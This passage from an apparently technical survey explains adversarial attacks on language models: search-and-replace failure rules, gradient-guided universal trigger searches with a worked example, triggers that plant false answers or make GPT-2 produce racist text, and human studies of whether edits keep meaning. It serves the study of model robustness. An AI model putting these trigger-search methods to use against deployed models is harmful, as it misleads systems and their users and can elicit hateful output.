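Yet each rule in the table is a minor fault on its own, flipping at most 4% of the correct answers. Together, the four rules for visual questions flip more than 10% of predictions. After people removed the rules they thought changed the meaning, sets of up to ten rules flipped an average of 14.2% of the correct answers to visual questions and 10.9% of the correct sentiment labels. Like SCPN's break rate, these totals aren't comparable with the flip rate of a single rule, but they show why the algorithm rewards rules that cause different failures.

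The flip rates may also be slightly higher than they would be on new inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the rules based on the failures they caused on the validation data and then reported flip rates on the same data, so some rules may have done well partly by luck.

### Limits of search-and-replace rules

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, surveyed ways of explaining a model after training. They found little research on rule-based explanations and described only two methods, SEARs and one that explains single neurons. They thought nobody was likely to reduce a whole neural network to a few simple rules. SEARs avoid that problem by describing only what breaks the model.

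SEARs can express only a small part of the changes that break a model. Like the SEA search, they work only on single sentences. Each rule changes one unbroken stretch of a sentence. Each tag stands for exactly one word, and no symbol stands for a phrase of variable length. A SEAR therefore cannot express "move the last clause to the front", although such changes fooled the sentiment classifier that Iyyer and colleagues attacked.

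An online worker's rewording of "Where is the blue van?" as "What is the blue van's location?" is also hard to turn into a rule. The two questions differ at both ends, so a rule would have to replace practically the whole sentence. Even with tags for "blue" and "van", the rule would not apply to "Where is the van?", which has one word fewer.

SEARs can't include conditions on meaning either. A rule can require that a noun follows "what", but not that the question is about a date, that the correct answer is a number, or that the picture shows two similar objects. The rules also can't cover anything except the question's wording. Nie points out that the method doesn't cover adding or deleting whole sentences, which matters for question-answering models. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences are one such addition.

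Developers can get around some of these limits by writing richer edits by hand. *perturber* (2026) describes a testing service with a fixed catalogue of edits that should preserve meaning. One edit adds thousands separators to large numbers, so that 1000 becomes 1,000. Others imitate common typing mistakes or change the case of random letters. The paper lists twelve cases in which such an edit led a language model to a wrong answer. But people chose the edits in advance, so the catalogue covers only weaknesses that somebody already suspected.

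### Describing failures in plain language

Language models have since made it possible to state rules in ordinary English, which can express conditions on meaning and changes to long texts. Most of the recent methods use English to describe the kinds of input on which a model fails. These descriptions aren't failure rules, because they don't specify an edit.

The simplest approach is to have a language model read the failures and sort them. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), the model goes through wrong outputs one at a time and assigns each to an error type, adding a new type when none fits.

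*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) first searches for failures by writing new test questions with checkable answers. Some questions explore new topics, and others are variations on questions that the tested model has already got wrong. The program then turns each failure into a vector that reflects both the question and the error, and groups similar vectors. For each group, it gives a language model a few typical failures and some borderline ones, pairing the borderline failures with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. The language model then describes what the failures have in common.

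The borderline pairs serve much the same purpose as the sentence and its adversary in the SEAR algorithm, since both show where success turns into failure. But the two questions in a borderline pair can differ in many ways and have different correct answers, so the pair doesn't isolate a cause. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the search found 19 groups with about 13 failures each, compared with four groups of about 60 on existing benchmarks. Depending on the model, the grouping procedure set aside 32% to 51% of failures as noise that didn't fit any pattern.

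A description can fit the known failures and still predict new ones badly. Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026), in *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, tested this with Llama-3.3-70B. They collected problems that the model got wrong in all five attempts on a standard mathematics benchmark. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote hypotheses about the model's weaknesses, and a scoring program kept the ones that best separated solved from unsolved problems. Llama wrote new problems to match ten of the best hypotheses, and the researchers removed faulty ones.

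The most successful hypothesis was that the model struggles with modular arithmetic, divisibility and properties of integers. The model solved only 45% of the new problems of this kind, compared with 77% on the original benchmark. For six of the ten hypotheses, it solved 90% or more of the new problems, so the supposed weakness did not appear. Each figure is based on 20 problems, so one more error lowers it by five points. Fu and colleagues also warn that the topic may not be the cause. A model might fail on a divisibility problem because of its phrasing, and solve the same problem when it is reworded.

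In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested whether automatic methods can recover failure patterns that researchers already know. They used 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with the skill it tests, and counted a skill as a known weakness if the model got at least a third of that skill's problems wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such skills, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. The researchers then gave four methods the errors without the labels. One method that prompted a language model came close to recovering the known patterns, but an earlier method that first grouped the problems by similarity did not.

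Stringham and colleagues used two numbers for each pattern. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall under the pattern, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. Similar figures would remove the ambiguity that Nie found in flip rates. The invented spelling rule that broke 24 of 40 correct answers would have an error ratio of 24/16 = 1.5 on those questions, whether the word is rare or common.

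### Edits written by language models

Two methods from 2026 do produce edits, and they test each edit by making it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) targets a reward model, a program that scores a language model's responses during its training. A second model, the explainer, reads two responses to the same prompt and describes features that may explain why one scored higher. To test a description, a language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The description passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

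This test is stricter than the one for a SEAR, which needs to work in only one direction. He and colleagues used the results to train the explainer to prefer descriptions that pass. For one reward model and a small explainer, the share of descriptions that passed both tests rose from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without such training. Even after training, in every combination of explainer and reward model they tried, more than half of the plausible descriptions failed. A description that passes doesn't necessarily identify a fault, since a reward model should reward some features.

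*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent counterpart to the SEAR algorithm. The method looks for details that sway a language model's decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions. A language model reads 30 sample inputs and proposes concepts that might matter, such as the formality of an application. For each concept, it writes one instruction for making the concept more prominent and another for removing it, then produces both versions of each test input. Unlike a SEAR, these instructions can apply to a whole résumé and leave the exact wording to the language model.

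This freedom makes it harder to keep everything else constant. The edit color→colour only adds one letter, but an instruction to make an application more formal may also make it longer or more confident. A language model therefore checked whether the two versions differed in anything besides the intended concept, and this check eliminated 42% of the candidates. It corresponds to the SEAR filter, but tests for side effects instead of equivalence.

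Arcuschin and colleagues ran a statistical test on each remaining concept. A language model can give different decisions on the same input by chance, but these changes should go in both directions about equally often. The researchers therefore counted the pairs in which the model accepted only the first version and the pairs in which it accepted only the second, and tested whether the difference was larger than chance would explain. The more concepts they tested, the stronger the evidence they required for each, because if many useless edits are tested, some will look effective by luck. They used up to 2,500 inputs, almost none of which had been used to propose the concepts.

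Across seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, the reported effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. In the loan task, a more formal tone raised Gemma 3 27B's approval rate by 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applications that mentioned a minority religion 3.7 points more often than paired versions that did not. These figures measure net change, unlike the flip rates of SEARs. If the religious detail turned 200 rejections into approvals and 108 approvals into rejections among 2,500 decisions, the net effect would be 3.7 points, although more than 12% of the decisions had changed.

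The method also differs from the SEAR algorithm in what counts as a failure. A loan application has no set correct decision, so a changed decision isn't automatically a mistake. Many of the edits change facts about the applicant, and someone has to decide whether those facts should matter. The tone edit is closest to a SEAR because it is meant to leave the applicant's finances and history unchanged. The published list also omits some influential edits. Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for influences that the models did not mention in their reasoning, so they dropped any concept that a model cited in more than 30% of the changed decisions.

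The language model that proposed the concepts was given only the inputs, not the decisions. It could suggest concepts that seemed likely to matter, such as gender or language skills, but had no evidence of what had changed a decision. The SEAR algorithm worked from observed failures, which is how it found a weakness as unlikely as a second question mark.

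## How is one phrase found that misleads a model on almost any input?

A SEAR changes words that are already in a sentence, so it can cause errors only where those words occur. Wallace and colleagues instead looked for a trigger, a short string that anyone can add to any input. A SEAR has to produce ordinary sentences with the same meaning as the originals, but the search for a trigger doesn't reward readable English. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, note that the triggers are often ungrammatical and easy to tell apart from natural text.

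The search is much wider because any word may follow any other. Wallace and colleagues relied on white-box access to guide it.

### The objective

Let t be the trigger, x an input from the dataset, and (t; x) the text with the trigger placed in front of the input. The search looks for the t that minimises

Eₓ[L(ỹ, f(t; x))]

Here f is the model, ỹ is the output the attacker wants, and Eₓ is the average over all inputs. L is the loss, a number that shrinks as the model gives ỹ more probability. For a classifier, the loss on one input is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the target label. This loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9, and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

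The search uses the loss as a proxy for the attack success rate. A slight change to a trigger usually leaves every predicted label unchanged, so the success rate provides no gradient, while the loss responds to any change in probability. However, a trigger with a lower loss can have a lower success rate. For example, a trigger that raises p to 0.99 on half of the inputs and leaves it at 0.01 on the rest fools a two-class model half the time, with an average loss of 2.3. Another trigger that raises p to 0.4 on every input never fools the model, yet its average loss is only 0.9. Wallace and colleagues therefore measured success separately and, unlike Ribeiro and colleagues, did so on inputs that the search had not used.

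For reading comprehension, the attacker puts a false answer, such as "donald trump", in the trigger and keeps it fixed while the search chooses the words around it. The loss measures how far the model is from marking the start and end of that false answer. Each trigger targets one type of question, such as "who" questions.

GPT-2 doesn't choose from a fixed list of answers, so Wallace and colleagues targeted a type of content. They wrote thirty racist statements and searched for a trigger that made GPT-2 likely to continue with text like them. At first they also averaged over texts a user might type after the trigger, but leaving these out gave similar results.

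### Estimating the effect of a swap

Because words are discrete, the program has to choose a whole word to swap in, and testing every option is slow. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words and a three-word trigger, the model would have to process the inputs almost 60,000 times to test every single-word swap.

Wallace and colleagues avoided this with an estimate that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, had introduced for attacks on single texts. The gradient g gives the slope of the loss along each coordinate of a word's vector. If a word with vector e′ replaces a word with vector e, the loss should change by roughly

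(e′ − e) · g

This dot product multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It is a first-order estimate, meaning it assumes the loss changes at a constant rate from e to e′. The program runs the model once, works backwards through it once to get g, and can then estimate the effect of every word in the vocabulary with simple arithmetic.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly swapped characters. In a news item about the centenary of Soweto, a South African township, they changed "mood" to "mooP", and a classifier switched its label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. Swapping whole words was harder because a new word can easily change the meaning of a sentence, so they allowed only swaps between words with similar vectors and the same part of speech. Under these and a few other restrictions, one or two swaps changed the model's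 answer on only 41 film-review sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. A trigger search doesn't need such restrictions because it replaces only words it added itself and leaves the review intact.

### One replacement by hand

In an invented example, an attacker wants a sentiment classifier to label positive reviews as negative. The trigger is one word, currently "the". The vocabulary has four words with two-dimensional vectors (real ones have hundreds of dimensions), and the batch contains two reviews, A and B. The gradient at "the" is (0.1, −0.6) for review A and (0.7, 0.2) for review B, so the average is (0.4, −0.2).

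| Word | Vector | Step from "the" | Estimated change, review A | Estimated change, review B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lamp | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| river | (2, 4) | (1, 3) | −1.7 | +1.3 | −0.2 |
| zoning | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

For "zoning", the step is (−1, 2) − (1, 1) = (−2, 1). Its dot product with the average gradient is (−2 × 0.4) + (1 × −0.2) = −1.0. This is the lowest value in the last column, so "zoning" is the most promising replacement.

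An attack on review A alone would choose "river", which should lower the loss on that review by 1.7 but raise it on review B by 1.3. Averaging the gradient over many inputs makes the search less likely to choose words that work on only a few of them.

The estimate can be far off, because the slope at "the" may not continue as far as "zoning". The program therefore keeps several good candidates and runs the model with each. Suppose the average loss with "the" is 2.0 and the program keeps two candidates, with estimated losses of 1.0 for "zoning" and 1.6 for "lamp". If the measured losses are 1.5 for "zoning" and 1.3 for "lamp", the program picks "lamp".

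### The whole search

For a longer trigger, the program repeats this replacement at each position:

1. Choose a length and fill the trigger with copies of "the".
2. Add the trigger to a batch of inputs and compute the average gradient for each word in the trigger.
3. At each position, use the dot product to find the k best replacements.
4. Go through the positions from left to right, measure the real loss with each candidate, and keep the b best versions of the trigger (a beam search with beam size b).
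5. Repeat with further batches until the trigger settles.

The sentiment attack used k = 20 and b = 1, so the program tried 20 words at each position and kept one. For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues kept five versions, which means up to 100 trials per position. Measuring several candidates instead of relying on the top estimate greatly improved the results. A wider beam made little difference for classification but helped considerably for reading comprehension, perhaps because the words around a planted answer have to fit together more closely. When the words of one "why" trigger were shuffled, its success rate fell from 31.6% to 1.7% on average, although a "who" trigger fell only from 34.4% to 27.8%.

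Starting the search from other words or restarting it at random led to similar final losses, so these models seem to have many effective triggers.

Some models required changes to the search. ELMo has no fixed list of word vectors to choose from, so the search replaced single characters instead. GPT-2 splits text into pieces of words, and a new piece can change how the surrounding text splits, so after each replacement the program turned the trigger back into plain text and split it again.

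### Results on the attacked models

Wallace and colleagues attacked a bidirectional LSTM sentiment classifier with word2vec embeddings. They barred words from a list of sentiment terms, because putting "awful" in front of a review would prove nothing. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The phrase therefore flipped at least 66% of the correct predictions, compared with 4% for the most damaging sentiment SEAR, though on a different classifier. Another phrase, "comedy comedy blutarsky", cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

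Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. On positive reviews, accuracy fell to 46% with a single word and to 13% with ten. A made-up word of four characters cut the accuracy of a version of the model with ELMo embeddings from 89.1% to 51.5% on positive reviews and from 90.1% to 52.2% on negative ones.

The natural language inference models failed more completely. Wallace and colleagues placed one word in front of the hypothesis and averaged the gradients of two networks with different designs, ESIM and DA. The word "nobody" reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailment examples from 89.49% to 0.03% and DA's from 89.46% to 0.15%. DA labelled 99.43% of these examples as contradictions. "Sad", "scared" and "championship" instead pushed 94% to 98% of them to the neutral label. ("Nobody" may also change what a hypothesis claims, so not every new answer is clearly a mistake.)

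Trigger words were less effective on contradiction examples, where the five best lowered accuracy by an average of 8 points for ESIM and 18 for DA. A phrase said to work on "almost any input" may therefore work only on inputs with a particular correct answer. Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference to the way these models recognise entailment.

An attack on SQuAD counted as successful only if BiDAF's answer matched the planted one exactly. The planted answer to "why" questions was a phrase about killing Americans. The table compares the full triggers with the planted answer placed alone in front of the passage.

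| Question type | Number of questions | Planted answer | Success, answer alone | Success, full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | a violent phrase | 0.6% | 31.6% |
| Who | 1,109 | donald trump | 13.8% | 48.3% |
| When | 713 | january 2014 | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Where | 478 | new york | 16.9% | 46.7% |

The surrounding words matter most for "why" questions, where the planted phrase alone had almost no effect. For "when" questions, the date alone achieved well over half of the full trigger's success, so BiDAF apparently needs little surrounding text to answer such a question with the first date it finds.

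The words surrounding the false answer in a trigger also worked with other answers. When Wallace and colleagues replaced only the violent phrase in the "why" trigger with a different one, the trigger's success rate rose from 31.6% to 44.5%. The other three triggers, given new answers, succeeded on 41% to 49% of questions. An attacker can therefore reuse a trigger with a new false answer without repeating the search.

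A trigger's position also affected how well it worked. The search had placed every trigger at the front of the passage. In a second set of triggers, built on two BiDAF networks at once, moving the "who" trigger to the end of the passage lowered its success rate from 34.4% to 13.5%, while the same move raised the "why" trigger's rate from 31.6% to 37.4%.

The attack on GPT-2 targeted a version with 117 million parameters. The trigger is a meaningless string of six tokens with odd capitals and run-together words, and it ends in a word for a racial group. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-2 continue this string 100 times and labelled the outputs by hand. They judged 63% to be explicitly racist, with declarations of hatred and threats of violence against black people. Most of the others were offensive in some other way or dealt with race, and 2% were neither offensive nor about race. When GPT-2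 continued the racial word by itself 100 times, only 2% of the outputs were explicitly racist, so that word alone does not explain the result.

The exact figure is uncertain. Each output received one of four labels, but the published shares are 63%, 20%, 25% and 2%, which add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong. The count also covers only continuations of the trigger alone. Wallace and colleagues show examples in which a user's own text follows the trigger, but they give no success rate for them.

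### Other ways to search

In the same year, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues independently published a search with nearly the same objective in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, but their method chooses words differently. It moves the current word's vector a short distance in the direction given by the gradient, then picks the vocabulary word whose vector is closest in direction to the result.

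This can lead to a different choice. In the worked example, a step of size 1 against the average gradient moves from (1, 1) to (0.6, 1.2). The word "river", at (2, 4), points in the same direction as (0.6, 1.2), so this method would select it, although it should lower the average loss by only 0.2. Wallace and colleagues tried a similar approach and found that choosing by dot product reached a good trigger faster.

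Behjati and colleagues tested their attack on models that sort news articles into four categories, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. One word, "abandonware", reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 93.42% to 49.72%, mostly by making it misclassify articles as science and technology. A single word had little effect on two variants of the network, whose accuracies were 87.92% and 89.07%, but three words reduced the accuracy of all three networks to between 25% and 29%.

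As with the inference models, some target categories were much easier to reach than others. Three words aimed at science and technology lowered the LSTM's accuracy to 26.8%, while three words aimed at sports left it at 69.18%. Behjati and colleagues suggest that technical vocabulary misleads the classifier easily because it is rare in other kinds of news. A single word worked far better at the beginning of an article than in the middle or at the end, but with ten words the position made no difference.

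Both of these searches need examples of the inputs they are meant to attack. *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement by generating its own examples. The program starts with repeated copies of "the" and uses the gradient estimate to swap words until the model is highly confident that the text belongs to a chosen class. The resulting texts, called class impressions, replace real inputs in an ordinary trigger search, though the attacker still needs the model's gradients. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) traces this idea to work on images, where a program altered random noise until a network confidently classified it as a certain object.

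For film reviews, the class impressions are lists of obvious sentiment words, such as "captivating" and "artistry" for the positive class. For natural language inference, they are incoherent, but triggers built on 400 of them still worked on real examples. The search rediscovered "nobody", which lowered ESIM's accuracy on entailment examples to 0.06%. Three-word triggers did less damage to ALBERT, a newer type of network that had been trained to recognise paraphrases. They lowered its accuracy from 95% to 45% on one class and from 80.9% to 61.6% on the other.

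In *MINIMAL*, the trigger "useless endurance useless" reduced accuracy on positive film reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%. This is the paper's most striking result but its weakest evidence for the method. Singla and colleagues report that they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary, but "useless" is a sentiment word, and a person might also find a review less positive with that word in front of it twice. The inference results support the method better because they do not depend on sentiment words.

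### Token-level searches on recent language models

*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) later used similar techniques to search for small additions to a question that make a model reason wrongly while still giving the right answer. The program inserts random tokens into the question, about one for every five original tokens, then uses gradients to find the most influential ones and choose better replacements for them. A language model checks each replacement and rejects those that change the meaning of the question.

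One question asked how many balloons Joan, Sally and Jessica have in total. The program inserted several stray tokens, including the fragment "amps-bal" just before "and Jessica". The attacked model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, still gave the correct answer, 16, but in its working it treated Amps-bal as a fourth child with two balloons and reached 18. That reading is fairly reasonable, which shows how hard it is to insert tokens without changing the question.

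Across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on average on 3.7% to 13.7% of the questions that a model had answered correctly. The gradients accounted for only part of this success. With Llama-3-8B on the GSM8K math problems, the full search succeeded on 14.7% of such questions, and random tokens alone succeeded on 10.0%.

Far more often, the added tokens made the answer wrong, on about 46% of the GSM8K questions with the full search and 41% with random tokens. These rates are high partly because Jiang and colleagues had the models state an answer before any reasoning. Llama-3-8B got only 16.1% of the original problems right this way, and such answers are probably easier to change. Each set of insertions also fits a single question, so the search yields adversarial examples rather than a failure rule.

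In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched the model's output instead of adding anything to the input. They estimated the probability of reaching the correct answer from successive points in a written solution and looked for single tokens where it dropped sharply. These tokens triggered failures in seven models on three mathematics benchmarks.

Ko and colleagues grouped these tokens by how the model chose them. Some were its first choice, made with little uncertainty. It chose others when it was uncertain, or because random sampling led it away from its first choice. Training the model to prefer a better token at that one position improved accuracy more in the uncertain and sampled cases than in the confident ones. The method pinpoints where an error begins, but it does not give an edit that would cause the same error on other problems.

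For ordinary classification, by contrast, *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) searched without gradients and found phrases that work across inputs. It attacked Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a question and returns a probability for each permitted answer. Jev answers in about 0.3 seconds, so trying thousands of phrases is practical.

The program keeps the 16 best phrases so far and makes 64 new ones in each round by substituting, inserting, deleting or rearranging words. It adds each phrase to the end of ten documents for which the correct answer is "yes" and measures the average probability that the model assigns to "no". The objective is almost the same as in 2019, but the program searches by trial and error instead of using the gradient. No phrase may contain a word that names the subject of the question, so an article about sport is still about sport after the phrase is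 added.

Liu and colleagues ran one search on each of nine datasets, including news, patents and court decisions, and tested the resulting phrases on new documents that Jev had classified correctly and confidently. The phrases changed 114 of 264 answers, or 43%, while a neutral note changed none. The rate ranged from 10% on news articles to 67% on patents. Simple commands to give the wrong answer had no effect.

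Most of the successful phrases were garbled questions about whether "no" or "false" was accurate. Their exact wording was essential, since no altered version that Liu and colleagues tried changed more than 4% of the answers across the nine datasets. Some of the original phrases also worked on other tasks. One phrase, found on full-length research papers with a question about computer science, changed 90% to 100% of Jev's answers on five other datasets, each with its own question. This was exceptional, as the average across all 72 pairings of a phrase with another dataset was 18%.

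## Do the edits keep the meaning of the text?

All of these searches count a change in the model's answer as an error, but it is an error only if the correct answer stayed the same. Critics of the early work said an edit should preserve the text's meaning and its correct label, and keep the wording natural. An edit can meet some of these requirements without meeting all of them.

### Meaning, label and wording

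The table gives rough verdicts on edits from several papers. The first three edits come from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020).

| Edit | Task | Same meaning? | Same correct label? | Natural wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the film → Skip the films | sentiment | almost | yes | yes |
| why → wherefore | modern or early modern English | yes | not always | dated |
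| hardly memorable → just memorable | sentiment | no | doubtful | slightly odd |
| President Bush → Chairman Bush | news topic | no | yes | no |
| What color is the tray? → How color is tray? | visual question | roughly | yes | no |

For a failure rule, it matters most that the edit keeps the correct label the same. Researchers usually check the meaning because texts with the same meaning nearly always have the same label, though the "wherefore" case is an exception. Natural wording matters if the claim is that ordinary users will run into the failure, or that an altered text will get past a human reader.

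Two texts also rarely mean exactly the same thing. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that many so-called paraphrases are only near-equivalents. "Can you play chess?" implies the question of whether someone knows the rules, but in some contexts it asks whether they are free for a game.

### Ratings of rules and paraphrases

Ribeiro and colleagues had 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing examine 20 SEARs for each task and accept only those that kept the meaning. On average they accepted 17.32 of the 20 sentiment rules but only 8.69 of the 20 for visual questions. All the rules had already passed the automatic semantic score.

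The rejected rules have different faults. One replaced "on" with "in", which changes the meaning of "What is on?" by turning it into "What is in?" Another deleted "on" after a verb, which turned "What are the planes parked on?" into "What are the planes parked?", which makes no sense. A third replaced verbs such as "are" with "is". "Where is the people gathered?" is ungrammatical but easy to understand, and the right answer is still the living room, so the model made a real mistake when it switched to "kitchen". The experts seem to have rejected this rule for its wording rather than its meaning.

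They were more lenient with sentiment. At least 20 of the 26 accepted the rule DET NOUN is→it is, which turns "The dialog is atrocious" into "It is atrocious". The new sentence is just as negative but no longer mentions the dialogue. The same goes for is→was, which changes the tense. Much of the gap between the two acceptance rates probably arises because a review can change in many details and keep its label, whereas changing one preposition can change the answer to a short question. Ribeiro and colleagues add that the sentiment rules contained fewer grammatical tags and were easier to judge.

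For single paraphrases, at least ten online workers compared each paraphrase with its original on a scale from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (exactly the same meaning), and it passed if the median rating was at least 4. The semantic score often ranked a worse paraphrase above a better one. When workers picked the closest in meaning of the five top-scoring adversarial paraphrases, the share of visual questions with an acceptable one rose from 36% to 45%, and the share of review sentences rose from 26% to 33%.

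Iyyer and colleagues tested whether the edited text kept its original label, not whether it kept its meaning. For each method and dataset, three workers labelled each of 100 adversarial examples, and the researchers measured how often the workers gave the original label (the validity rate). The last column below is the validity rate times the break rate, a rough estimate of the share of examples each method broke with a valid paraphrase.

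| Dataset | Method | Examples broken | Valid | Broken × valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment) | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 32% |
| SST (sentiment) | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 14% |
| SICK (inference) | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 26% |
| SICK (inference) | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 17% |

SCPN still leads after this correction. The estimate is probably a little low, since an example with several adversarial paraphrases needs only one of them to be valid. Workers also disagree with the official label of some unaltered sentences, so the paraphraser did not cause every invalid case.

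A valid label doesn't guarantee a good paraphrase. One review called a film "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style". SCPN's version dropped the first two adjectives and began "so he 's filmed in a natural , unforced style". It is still praise, but no longer clearly about the film. In a separate test on general sentences, workers judged 62.3% of SCPN's outputs to be grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% to be ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% not to be paraphrases at all. The figures for back-translation were nearly the same. Paraphrasing programs evidently don't always preserve meaning, although Morris and colleagues wrote that paraphrases do so by definition.

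### Synonym replacements

Many later attacks replaced words with supposed synonyms, which is simpler than paraphrasing a whole sentence. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) derived word-replacement rules that they called semantics-preserving. They printed three altered news items that fooled all 63 of their models. The edits changed "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush" and the company Nortel Networks to "Nortel Web", and had lawmakers wanting to "contract" NASA's budget rather than cut it.

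The replacements came from WordNet, a database that groups words by shared senses. Words that share a sense aren't always interchangeable. "President" and "chairman" can both mean someone who presides over an organisation, but only "president" is a title for the head of the American government. Yuan and colleagues required the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one. An earlier attack had also used a language model to filter out words that didn't fit the context. They left out this check because it would have removed about 65% of the candidates.

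These swaps do limited harm when sorting news by topic, because a story about "Chairman Bush" and tax cuts is still about politics. They are harder to defend in sentiment classification. One rule for positive film reviews replaces "average" with "mediocre", which is more critical, and another replaces "brilliant" with "brainy", which is fainter praise. A model that then rates the review as less positive may be right. The attack could also change up to 30% of the words in a text, so small shifts in meaning could add up.

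Morris and colleagues measured how common such problems were in two well-known attacks. GeneticAttack, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), repeatedly mutates and recombines sets of synonym swaps. TextFooler, from 2019, starts with the words that most affect the model's prediction. The 2018 paper had reported that people found GeneticAttack's altered texts similar to the originals and labelled them correctly.

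Morris and colleagues suspected that raters shouldn't be asked whether two texts are "similar", because long passages that differ in a few words look similar even if they say different things. They instead showed workers both texts with the differences highlighted and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each of 100 successful examples for every pairing of attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed.

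A grammar checker found more errors after the edit than before in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. For example, "a grating, emaciated flick" became "a grates, lanky flick". Workers shown a shuffled list of real and altered film-review sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum similarity between the vectors of a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the original and edited sentences, and rejected edits that added grammar errors. They set both similarity thresholds using surveys of human raters. The table shows how these changes affected attacks on BERT. IMDb, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes are collections of reviews, and MNLI is a second inference dataset.

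| Dataset | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict | Success, original | Success, strict | Success, strict but without the word check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

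The last column shows that the attack had succeeded mainly by replacing words with others that were not close enough in meaning. Removing the grammar check instead raised success by less than two points on every dataset. A strict threshold also blocks some harmless swaps, so some of the lost successes were valid. The remaining successes include some clear model errors, such as BERT switching its prediction from negative to positive when "film" became "films".

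Loose checks had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack, but under identical checks GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, at 12.0% against 10.6% on Rotten Tomatoes. Another evaluation, *Elephant in the Room* (2020), found that most attacks fooled their targets but often produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve the original label.

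### A larger human study

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the most extensive test of human reactions in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They asked 378 adults to judge more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of up to 50 words each. Nine word-replacement attacks produced the altered reviews, all of which fooled a small variant of BERT. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later they compared altered reviews with the originals.

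| Texts | Given the original label | Meaning kept (1–4) | Suspected of alteration | Judged to have added grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | – | 21.4% | – |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% | 40.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| FGA (a faster GeneticAttack) | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% | 34.5% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 55.9% | 16.4% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 50.6% | 29.0% |

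Participants gave 28% of the altered texts a label other than the original one. But they did the same with 11% of the unaltered texts, so the edits account for only about 17 percentage points.

Readers usually gave TextFooler's texts the right label, although half of the edits seemed to add grammar errors and the meaning often shifted. CLARE's edits seemed to add the fewest errors of any attack, but readers then agreed with the original label barely more often than chance. CLARE and BAE choose replacements with a model trained to fill in missing words, and a word can fit a gap without being a synonym of the original. For example, both "wonderful" and "dreadful" fit in "The film was ___". A grammar check would therefore approve many of the edits most likely to change the correct label.

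Automatic grammar checks were unreliable. The checker that Morris and colleagues used found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts in this study, far fewer than people reported.

The study covers only sentiment in short English texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues also sampled lightly and heavily edited texts in equal numbers, which may not match what the attacks usually produce. Heavier editing made texts more suspicious and less clear, but had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the original label.

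The results don't carry over directly to SEARs, which usually change one or two words. People can also vet SEARs once for a whole dataset, while an attack that picks new words for every text gives them far more to check.

### Does a trigger change the correct label?

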